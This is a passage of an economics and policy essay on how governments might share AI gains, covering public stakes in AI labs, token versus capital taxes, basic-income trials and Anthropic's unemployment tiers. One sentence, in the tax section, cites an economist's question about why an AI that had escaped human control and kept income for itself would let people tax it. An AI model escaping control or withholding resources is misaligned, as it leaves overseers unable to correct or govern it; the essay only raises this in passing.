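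These results help less than they seem to. S. 4825 lapses when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so supporters would need four Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. Congress can pass taxes by a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but that procedure probably wouldn't allow the board seats and the forced break-ups. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to concentrate on data centres, safety, cybersecurity, workers and civil rights, and doesn't list public shareholdings among their main priorities.

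President Trump is open to public stakes in principle. In June he said that the government might take shares in AI laboratories and called a partnership "a beautiful thing", hours after his former AI adviser David Sacks had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalisation. In late November he said that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and that it was "probably not too late". He also worried about lawsuits over insider trading, according to Townhall (2026), and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia doesn't need government help. As of early December Trump hadn't raised the idea with the company. The government has no unpaid grants to convert into Nvidia shares, as it had with Intel, but Primack thinks it has another kind of leverage because Nvidia's board recently reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump intervened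 on his behalf.

A 50 per cent levy therefore looks very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, and courts might strike it down if it did. A small stake that companies accept is much more likely, because the president and some of the companies have shown interest in it. Its size would depend largely on what the companies wanted in return.

### The government as owner and regulator

Companies might support public ownership in the hope of more lenient regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. Suppose an agency is considering whether to delay a risky model, and the delay would reduce its developer's value by $20 billion. With a 5 per cent stake, the public would lose $1 billion, or about $3 per person. With a 50 per cent stake, it would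 lose $10 billion, or about $29 per person, and politicians would face complaints from people who receive dividends.

The federal government already faces a version of this conflict, since it takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits and also regulates them. A 5 per cent stake would add less to its interest in their success than the tax does. But the tax applies to every company at the same rate, whereas a stake in only one gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. Altman's plan is therefore considerably safer if all the leading laboratories take part than if only OpenAI does.

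Equal stakes in every company create a different problem, because they give the owner's representatives a reason to discourage competition. If two rivals each earn $10 billion and a price war would reduce this to $4 billion each, an owner of half of both would lose $6 billion, even though customers would benefit. Sanders's bill directs the commissioners to promote fair competition and forbids them to coordinate rival companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the same commission would choose directors for all of the companies and give them the same goals.

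One reply is to make the public's shares non-voting. Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no right to special information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. This prevents officials from running the company through its board, but they still have an interest in its profits, and the Intel papers suggest that officials can put pressure on a company without any votes. Non-voting owners are also easier to cheat, for example if the company sells cheap new shares to its founders. A small public stake would therefore need protection against dilution.

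Another reply is to give the shares to independent trustees. Sanders's seven commissioners would serve for five years, couldn't own AI shares, and couldn't work for an AI company for five years afterwards. The president could dismiss them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency, and no more than four could belong to the same party. However, the president would choose all seven from lists supplied by the leaders of the two chambers, who in 2027 will both be Democrats. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also become less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal.

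The bill requires the commissioners to promote workers' welfare, public safety and the environment as well as financial solvency, and the directors they appoint may pursue these goals at the shareholders' expense. This makes leniency on safety less likely, but any profit the directors give up for other goals reduces the payments to households. The fund will therefore be worse at earning money, at restraining the companies, or at both, than if it had only one of these jobs.

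Congress could give the two jobs to different bodies. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do. They would have to renew it every ten years and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Her framework, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes, isn't yet a bill and gives the public no shares. A separate fund with non-voting shares could collect the money while the charter authority dealt with safety. Because the fund couldn't use votes to demand a dividend, it would need the right to sell its shares.

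## Taxes on AI and capital that pay for transfers

A government can also share the gains from AI without owning any shares, by taxing companies and investors and paying the money out to everyone. One option is a token tax, which charges for each unit of text or data that an AI model processes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed a bill to create one, and Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. The main alternative is to tax capital in general, including the chips and robots that AI runs on. Growiec and colleagues compare the two taxes in a single model and conclude that a token tax could reduce inequality for a while, but a capital tax would keep reducing it.

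### Hardware, people and AI in one model

The model by Growiec and colleagues splits production into physical action and thinking. Machines of every kind, including chips and robots, perform the physical action and count as physical capital, K. People and AI software supply the thinking, S, that directs the machines. In symbols, Y = F(K, S) and S = G(H, AI), where Y is output, H is human thinking and AI is thinking done by software. Hardware and thinking are complements, since neither a robot nor its instructions can produce anything without the other. When one becomes scarcer relative to the other, its share of income rises.

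The three scenarios differ in how human and artificial thinking combine. If AI remains a tool, it is useful only when people work with it. AI keeps improving while the number of people barely changes, so people are the scarce input. The share of income going to AI services rises temporarily, then falls back towards zero.

If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the tasks that still need them. AI raises output by much more than in the first scenario, and its share of income may stay high for longer, but people eventually become the bottleneck again and AI's share declines.

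Under full automation, software can do every essential task, and companies can copy it onto any suitable chip almost immediately. Thinking becomes plentiful while hardware becomes scarce, so physical capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent and the shares going to workers and AI software approach zero.

A simple formula of the same type shows how this happens. Let Y = 2KS/(K + S), with S = H + AI under full automation. Hardware's share of income is then S/(K + S). In the table, human thinking (H) is always 100 and the other quantities are invented.

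| Stage | Hardware | AI thinking | Total income | Hardware's share | AI's share | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 0 | 120 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Early | 200 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle | 400 | 900 | 571 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Late | 4,000 | 99,900 | 7,692 | 96% | 4% | under 0.01% |

### Why a token tax could lose its base

A 20 per cent token tax on income from AI services would collect 5 per cent of total income in the early stage and less than 1 per cent in the late stage. The same rate on income from hardware would collect 10 per cent early and 19 per cent late. Token tax revenue would still rise as the economy grows, from 10 units to 59, but a basic income funded by it would fall further and further behind the owners' incomes.

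In the early stage, a token tax can reduce inequality more than a capital tax that raises the same amount. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, so the money would come from fewer, richer people.

Their token tax is a percentage of what AI services earn. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 per cent to a price of $10, but if the price fell to 10 cents, the tax would be ten times the price. Falling prices wouldn't shrink the base of a per-token tax, but many users would switch to models they could run on their own computers. A percentage tax avoids that problem but is easier to dodge, because a company that owns both the model and the data centre can charge less for the software and more for the hardware. Growiec and colleagues note that owners could manipulate the price of AI services more easily than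 the rent on capital.

### The assumptions behind the result

The forecast for the capital share depends on hardware remaining scarce. Growiec and colleagues assume that hardware and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, this would keep hardware's share constant, because in the formula above the share depends only on the ratio of S to K. The share approaches 100 per cent only if thinking keeps outgrowing hardware. That is plausible, since better software gets more thinking out of the same chips, but hardware could keep pace if robots became very good at building chip factories and more robots.

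The model also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only good AI model could charge much more than that, and AI's share might then never fade. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study this case in a model where workers build AI and a monopolist sells it. At first, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the workers whom AI can replace, so the government also has to tax the engineers and researchers whose wages AI raises. Later, a tax on profits is enough. The profit tax therefore becomes more useful over time, while the token tax in the other model becomes less useful. Jackson and Kanik's model has no physical capital, so hardware can't become the bottleneck.

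A government that doesn't know which model is more accurate could tax unusually high profits, whoever earns them. *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, by the Windfall Trust, proposes a version of this in which the most profitable companies pay higher rates, but the proposal relies on countries coordinating.

Growiec and colleagues assume that AI systems serve their owners and that people still control the tax office. If AI systems kept the income for themselves, it isn't clear that anyone could tax them. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI that had escaped human control would let people tax it.

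The model also includes almost no behavioural responses. It assumes that households save enough to keep the economy growing and that owners don't invest less when a tax reduces their returns. This matters a great deal for the comparison because the usual objection to a capital tax is that it discourages investment.

### Consumption, chips and land as tax bases

Korinek and Lockwood do include saving decisions, and they would not start with a capital tax. They expect taxes on wages to fail first. In their model, a wage tax can raise at most a fraction s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output at a labour share of 60 per cent, and 9.5 per cent at a labour share of 10 per cent. All American taxes together raise about 25 per cent of national output. With the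 same ε, a wage tax alone couldn't raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 per cent.

Their main replacement is a tax on consumption. Suppose it adds 25 per cent to prices. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now. If she invests the money at 10 per cent for a year, she can buy $88 worth. Waiting still gets her 10 per cent more, so the tax gives her no reason to save less. A 50 per cent tax on her investment income would leave her with $105, so waiting would get her only 5 per cent more. The consumption tax also reaches existing wealth, because owners pay it whenever they spend.

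A consumption tax doesn't reach wealth that owners never spend. Someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year, including $20 million in tax, pays 0.02 per cent of his fortune. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect capital taxes to take over once AI companies put nearly all their income into more AI, and they propose a yearly harvest for that case.

The two papers disagree most about the years before that point.

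| What the government taxes | Korinek and Lockwood | Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | The main tax while people still do most of the spending | Reduces inequality, but by less than a capital tax |
| AI tokens | Early, but only on personal use | Helpful early, with almost no effect later |
| Chips and robots | Mainly later, because an early tax discourages investment | Helpful both early and late |
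| Land | Worth taxing at any time, since nobody can make less of it | Similar to a capital tax but weaker |

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax, as countries with a value-added tax exempt firms' purchases from suppliers. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no tax on the tokens, though its customers would still pay tax on what it sold. The exemption makes sense for raising money efficiently, but it will disappoint people who want employers to pay for replacing workers. Korinek and Lockwood cite an argument on those people's side, by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that a tax on robots or tokens could push inventors towards tools that help workers. That argument no longer holds once people's labour has lost most of its value.

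Growiec and colleagues survey other options, including taxes on land and electricity. Land can't move abroad, and meters already measure how much electricity a data centre uses. However, natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of national income, so taxes on them would raise little at first. A government could instead limit how many chips and robots companies may build, and auction the permits. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before building anything, which would leave fewer opportunities for evasion.

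Others, including the economist Thomas Piketty, favour a tax on wealth, which would reach founders who never sell their shares or pay themselves a dividend. But a wealth tax takes a smaller proportion of income when returns are high. An annual tax of 2 per cent takes 40 per cent of the income from an investment that returns 5 per cent, but only 10 per cent if the investment returns 20 per cent. It is therefore poorly suited to an AI boom unless the rate rises with returns.

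Weinzierl thinks economists worry too much about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, and he argues that these taxes make the economic system legitimate in people's eyes, a benefit that could far outweigh the lost investment. He is probably right that voters would demand such a tax if a few owners became extremely rich. But he doesn't show how high the rate could go before investment suffered.

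### Whether a basic income alone reduces inequality

All these taxes could pay for a universal basic income. Growiec and colleagues claim that a basic income does not by itself change inequality, because an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged.

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 90, and each receives 50. Their incomes become 60 and 140. The gap is still 80, so the claim holds for absolute differences. But the poorer person's income rises from a ninth of the richer person's to three sevenths, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

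The paper's measure of inequality also falls, because it divides each income by the mean before calculating the variance. The mean rises from 50 to 100, so the scaled incomes go from 0.2 and 1.8 to 0.6 and 1.4, and their variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected", but in this example it halves.

Their broader point still holds, because the 100 units in this example weren't collected from anyone, and a real government has to collect the money it pays out. If two people have incomes of 10 and 90, and the government pays each of them 5 and charges each of them 5, nothing changes. If it raises the same 10 units with a 10 per cent tax on both incomes, they end up with 14 and 86. If the richer person pays the whole tax, they end up with 15 and 85.

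A basic income, like any fixed payment, would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues propose tying it to income from capital.

### What basic-income trials found about work

No country has a permanent universal basic income. Researchers have instead given money to a limited number of people for a few years and compared them with similar people who did not get it.

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran one of the largest recent trials of cash payments, partly with money from Sam Altman. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois and paid them $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less in income, not counting the payments. Each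 dollar of the $12,000 yearly payment therefore reduced other income by roughly 12 cents.

A smaller German trial found no such fall in working hours. About 120 people between 21 and 40, all living alone, received €1,200 a month for three years, and both they and the comparison group worked about 40 hours a week. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall of an hour or so a week.

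Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found work. In the first year they worked as much as other unemployed people. In the second year they worked about six days more, but the government changed the rules for other unemployed people that year, which makes the comparison less reliable.

These trials make it unlikely that people would give up work in large numbers within a few years of receiving a modest payment. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent national scheme, mainly because participants knew the money would stop. Someone with 36 working years ahead of her who receives $36,000 over three years is only $1,000 a year richer if she spreads it over her career, which gives her little reason to leave a good job. A permanent payment at the same rate would make her $12,000 a year richer.

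Several studies suggest that people respond to how long the money will last. In experiments in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, the government guaranteed some families a minimum income for three years and others for five. Gary Burtless and David Greenberg reported in 1982 that men with the five-year guarantee cut their work more. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced American lottery winners' earnings by about 50 cents, four times the figure from the OpenResearch trial.

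In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. It promised adults in 80 other villages the same amount for two years. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people did not work less overall, but many moved from paid jobs to their own small businesses. Those with the longer promise started more businesses, although both groups had received the same amount by then. A longer promise can therefore encourage investment as well as discourage work, and the balance may be very different in a poor village and a rich city.

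The people in these trials also weren't taxed to fund the payments. Paying 340 million Americans $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, roughly an eighth of national income, and the taxes to fund it could discourage work or investment too. A trial with 1,000 people scattered over two states also can't show what happens to wages and rents when everyone receives the money. Alaska's dividend does go to nearly every resident, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it left overall employment unchanged while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little to live on.

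Weinzierl suspects that nobody can know the full effects of a large, indefinite basic income until somebody tries one. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that pays poorly. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as the structure it gives their days or the friendships it creates for others.

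How much a fall in working hours matters also depends on what AI can do. If AI can do everything, output barely falls when someone stops working. If some essential tasks still need people, each lost hour reduces output a lot, but wages are also high and fewer people need the payment.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the US government base its response on how bad unemployment gets. The framework, which Anthropic (2026) calls initial, has three tiers.

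| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for every American, payments that top up the wages of people who had to take a worse job, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people who have exhausted it, rules that slow the pace at which firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | New taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or AI use, to pay for a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or bigger capital accounts |

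For the highest tier, Anthropic names possible policies but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. It promises to pay its "fair share" without naming an amount. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $200 million to research, including trials of public policies. A sceptic could point out that special taxes on AI companies appear only at a level of unemployment that America has never had, though the first tier allows capital accounts to receive shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no influence on their analysis.

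It is unclear when the top tier would begin. Gizmodo interprets the threshold as unemployment above 25 per cent, the level of the Great Depression. It could also be about 15 per cent, since the highest monthly figure since the Second World War was just under that, in April 2020. American unemployment was far below either level in June 2026, at 4.2 per cent, according to Fortune (2026), and Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market.

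### What an unemployment trigger would miss

In the imaginary town, AI raised income by half and labour's share of it fell from 60 to 44 per cent, but nobody lost a job. A scheme that paid out only once unemployment reached 10 per cent would never have paid anything.

More detailed models show the same problem. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the workers whom AI can replace all find other work, but their wages fall while the economy grows. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four possible futures for the US budget. In one, no jobs disappear, but the richest fifth of Americans get all the extra income from AI. In the most severe, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points in that scenario, because most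 of the people without jobs stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. That would raise the rate from 4.2 per cent to about 6 per cent, well below Anthropic's second tier.

These futures are illustrations, and Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities to them. Anthropic also recognises the problem and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and the labour share. But it doesn't specify what should happen when these measures disagree with the unemployment rate.

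A different trigger would also have problems. Suppose Congress had passed a basic income that began when the labour share fell below 53 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first figure for the second quarter of 2026 would have started the payments, and its later revision would have cancelled them.

Someone also has to certify the number. President Trump dismissed the head of the bureau in August 2025, hours after it published weak employment figures. A trigger worth hundreds of billions of dollars would give presidents and companies a much stronger motive to interfere. Certification would be even harder if the law required AI to be the cause, because economists already disagree about how much of the fall in the labour share AI has caused.

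The United States has used triggers since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that the triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. One standard test requires a state's unemployment rate to be at least 120 per cent of its level in the previous two years. A state where unemployment rises and stays high eventually fails this test, so the benefits can end while people still need them. This flaw would do the most harm if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

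### Acting early and waiting

Even if a trigger works perfectly, a government that waits for it can buy fewer AI shares if prices rise in the meantime. If it puts $1,000 of shares into each person's account and prices then quadruple, each account is worth $4,000, whereas $1,000 spent after the rise buys only a quarter as many shares. Anthropic puts capital accounts in its lowest tier for this reason, although it acknowledges that they grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

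Agencies also need time to prepare. During the pandemic, many US states took months to start paying emergency unemployment benefits and made billions of dollars of improper payments, partly because their computer systems were old. A country that waits until unemployment reaches 10 per cent to set up an office to collect a token tax, or a system to make payments, would have the same problems on a larger scale.

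On the realist view, the greatest drawback of waiting is political, because Congress may never pass the tax once workers have lost their leverage. Passing a law now, with a tax that starts only when a trigger is reached, only partly solves this. Until then, nobody receives the payments, so people have no personal reason to defend them, while the companies that would pay the tax have a strong reason to seek repeal.

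Acting early can also be a mistake. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a tax on chips would slow useful investment for little benefit. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, the entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg suggests collecting the money now, setting it aside and deciding later how to support displaced workers. This would build the tax system and a reserve before anybody needs them, but a large fund without recipients would tempt any government short of money.

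A standing tax on capital income needs no trigger. In the town, a 10% tax on all such income would have paid each resident $4,000 before AI and $8,400 afterwards. Owners could fairly object that they were paying before AI had produced any gains.

The town could meet that objection by tying the rate to the labour share. Suppose the rate is one per cent for every point the labour share is below 60 per cent. Owners pay nothing before AI. At a labour share of 44 per cent they pay 16 per cent of $8.4 million, which gives each resident $13,440. If the statisticians later revised the labour share to 44.5 per cent, the payment would drop to $13,020 instead of stopping.

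## The case for relying on existing taxes and markets

Even a tax tied to the labour share needs a new law, a reliable statistic and a Congress willing to defend both against the companies that pay it. Opponents of AI-specific schemes would rely instead on competition, which they expect to pass most of the gains from AI to customers as lower prices, and on existing taxes, which they expect to collect a share of the remaining profits. They also think a special scheme would introduce government mistakes in response to a problem that may never arise.

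### How much innovators keep

The usual evidence that markets share the gains from new technology widely is a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. AIER, a free-market research institute, attributes this to competition, which forces innovators to cut prices and improve their products.

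Nordhaus estimated how much profits above the ordinary return on capital rose as productivity grew in businesses outside farming. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of what a new method saves, and that this share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up, while the saving itself lasts. If people discount future benefits at a yearly rate r, the innovator's share of the total saving is 0.07 × r/(r + 0.2), which is 2.2 per cent when r is 9 per cent.

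An AI company that began with 30 per cent and lost only 5 per cent of that a year would end up with 19 per cent. Such a company is plausible. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) finds fierce competition among developers now, but also economies of scale that may later concentrate the market. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the largest company can undercut the rest. For now, competition is limiting developers' share of the gains, much as Nordhaus would expect. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which also fear cheaper Chinese models.

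A more basic problem is that the 2.2 per cent leaves out ordinary profits. It measures innovators' share, but not how everyone else divides the remaining 97.8 per cent. In the late stage of the example based on Growiec and colleagues' model, only 4 per cent of income went to AI software, while 96 per cent went to the owners of chips and robots. Nordhaus's estimate could be right in that economy and workers would still receive almost none of the income.

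### What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

More recent evidence concerns consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The answers implied that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million users and twelve months, that is a surplus of $172 billion a year, about twelve times what consumers worldwide spent on such tools. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

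Answers varied widely around the average. The median user wanted only $11.48 a month, or about $138 a year, while 12 per cent of users refused even $500. For someone earning $60,000, $138 would make up for a pay cut of about 0.2 per cent. The questions were hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in cash.

The ratio of twelve to one covers only household chatbots, so it leaves out what businesses pay for AI and what they gain from it. Much of the revenue from AI comes from business use. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by the amount they use accounted for 79 per cent of the 2026 figure.

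### Slow adoption and fast revenue

People who think there is time to wait can point to the US Census Bureau's surveys of firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using it in a little under five years. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

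These figures are proportions of firms, so they may not reflect how much money is involved. A hairdresser counts as much as a bank, and a company that earned an extra $1 million from AI last year and $1 billion this year is in McKinsey's 37 per cent both times. Large companies are further ahead. More than half of the 500 largest American companies by revenue each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A 2024 study by Tania Babina and colleagues, cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster, but that the gains went mainly to firms that were already large.

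R Street's objection that the leading laboratories have no profits to share is weakening. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier and equal to only 4 per cent of its revenue. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of that came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into its shares.

The owners of AI companies have already gained a lot. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and at the offer price its seven co-founders' combined stake of about 10 per cent was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The listing also lets ordinary savers buy in. One analytics firm expects index funds to buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, but the offer covered only about 5 per cent of the company,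 so these funds would own less than 2 per cent of it.

### Pay and jobs so far

As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence that AI had disrupted the labour market on a large scale. The most debated exception is young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

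The gap doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs, because it would also appear if employment fell by 10 per cent in exposed jobs and rose by 11 per cent in others. Sceptics think part of it is due to interest rates, which rose in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and sharply reduced hiring of young programmers. The study is a reason to watch entry-level hiring, but it can't yet support a forecast for the whole workforce.

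The evidence on the labour share is harder for supporters of existing taxes and markets to dismiss. The Commerce Department's measure, which covers the whole economy, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure is now 53.0 per cent, compared with an average of about 55.6 per cent this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*. But that measure fell by roughly six points between 2000 and 2012, before today's AI existed, so a further fall of two or three points could easily have other causes.

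### Whether existing taxes would collect the money

Suppose an AI company makes a taxable profit of $100 billion in the United States. The federal government takes 21 per cent, or $21 billion. If the company pays out the other $79 billion to American shareholders who owe the top dividend tax rate of 23.8 per cent, the government collects another $18.8 billion. It then has almost 40 per cent of the profit without any new law, a larger share than most proposals for AI would take.

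In practice the dividend tax would collect much less, because pension funds, charities and foreigners pay little or no American tax on their dividends. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated in 2016 that only about a quarter of American company shares were in taxable accounts. On that basis, the dividend tax would bring in $4.7 billion instead of $18.8 billion, and the government's total would be about 26 per cent. Founders who never sell their shares can avoid tax on the gain, because American law resets the taxable gain to zero when they die.

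Existing taxes also raise less from an extra dollar of profit than from an extra dollar of wages. For a worker in the 22 per cent income tax bracket, payroll and income taxes together take about 35 per cent of what an employer spends on an extra hour of work. If AI turns that spending into profit, the government loses about $35 in tax on every $100 and collects about $26 instead. Revenue would grow only if AI enlarged the economy enough to make up the difference.

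Other countries would do worse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the gains from AI as a markup that companies charge for access to their models. A British customer of OpenAI typically signs a contract with its Irish company or its American parent. Suppose a British firm replaces £10 million of wages with £4 million of AI services bought this way. If Britain had been collecting 35 per cent of the wages, it loses £3.5 million. Its 25 per cent corporation tax on the £6 million the firm saves would bring in £1.5 million, but the other £4 million leaves the country as a deductible cost. The model assumes the size of the markup instead of estimating it, so it shows how the loss would happen but not its size.

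A defender of existing taxes can accept all of this and propose fixing those taxes. Congress could raise the corporate rate to 28 per cent, which would bring in another $7 billion from the company in the example, and could tax gains at death. It wouldn't have to define AI, value a private laboratory or choose commissioners. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also sees no need to invent new mechanisms, and thinks a government that wants to regulate AI companies should do so directly instead of buying votes on their boards. Fixing existing taxes is much better than doing nothing, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a higher corporate rate needs a vote in Congress just as a token tax does.

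### Judging schemes as governments would run them

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 of a "nirvana" approach to policy, which makes government look better by comparing a real market with an ideal government. Opponents of AI-specific schemes make the same complaint, and non-ideal theory supports them. If we assume that companies will cheat and lobby, we should also assume that officials will make mistakes, favour their friends and think about the next election.

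R Street applies this to the Sanders bill. A president who had promised voters a dividend might push the companies into short-sighted risks to deliver it, especially shortly before an election. Lenders might also expect the government to rescue a company it partly owned, and so stop checking whether the company could repay them, a problem economists call moral hazard. R Street's example is the government-sponsored enterprises, the best known of which are the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government rescued both in 2008, even though their debt was sold with a notice that the government did not guarantee it.

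The rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is good evidence that investors can be right to ignore official denials of government backing. It is weaker evidence against public shareholdings, because in the same year the government also rescued the insurer AIG and many banks in which it had owned no shares. A large enough AI company might be rescued whether or not the public owned a share. The Treasury has also received more than $300 billion in dividends from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, after putting in about $190 billion.

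The test has to apply to existing taxes as well. Congress might mismanage an AI fund, but it can also cut existing taxes, as it did in 2017 when it lowered the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent. Opponents of a new scheme tend to compare a badly run version of it with a tax system that works as written. This reverses the mistake Demsetz criticised, which was to compare existing institutions with an ideal alternative.

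A fair comparison allows for some waste on both sides. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Suppose a scheme takes $100 billion from rich owners, loses $20 billion to administration and lobbying, and discourages investment that would have earned the same owners another $15 billion. Poor households gain $80 billion and owners lose $115 billion. The scheme is worth having if a dollar is worth at least 1.44 times as much to the households as to the owners. Most people would accept that ratio for a destitute family and a billionaire, but fewer would if lobbyists had steered the $80 billion to people who were already well off.

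### Buying shares at the top of a boom

The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each period, investors overinvested in a technology that did change the economy, and prices then fell. AI-related investment will probably exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

Marciniak reports that during the telecoms boom, capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later carried internet traffic. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so an AI crash would leave less behind. But many of the companies now building data centres are very profitable, unlike the indebted newcomers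 of the 1990s.

A public fund that bought AI shares at the wrong time would share investors' losses. The Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. A fund that had bought $10 billion of them at the opening price would have lost about $1.3 billion by the end of the day. If an AI crash were followed by a recession, an AI fund would also tend to lose value just when tax revenue was falling and more people needed help.

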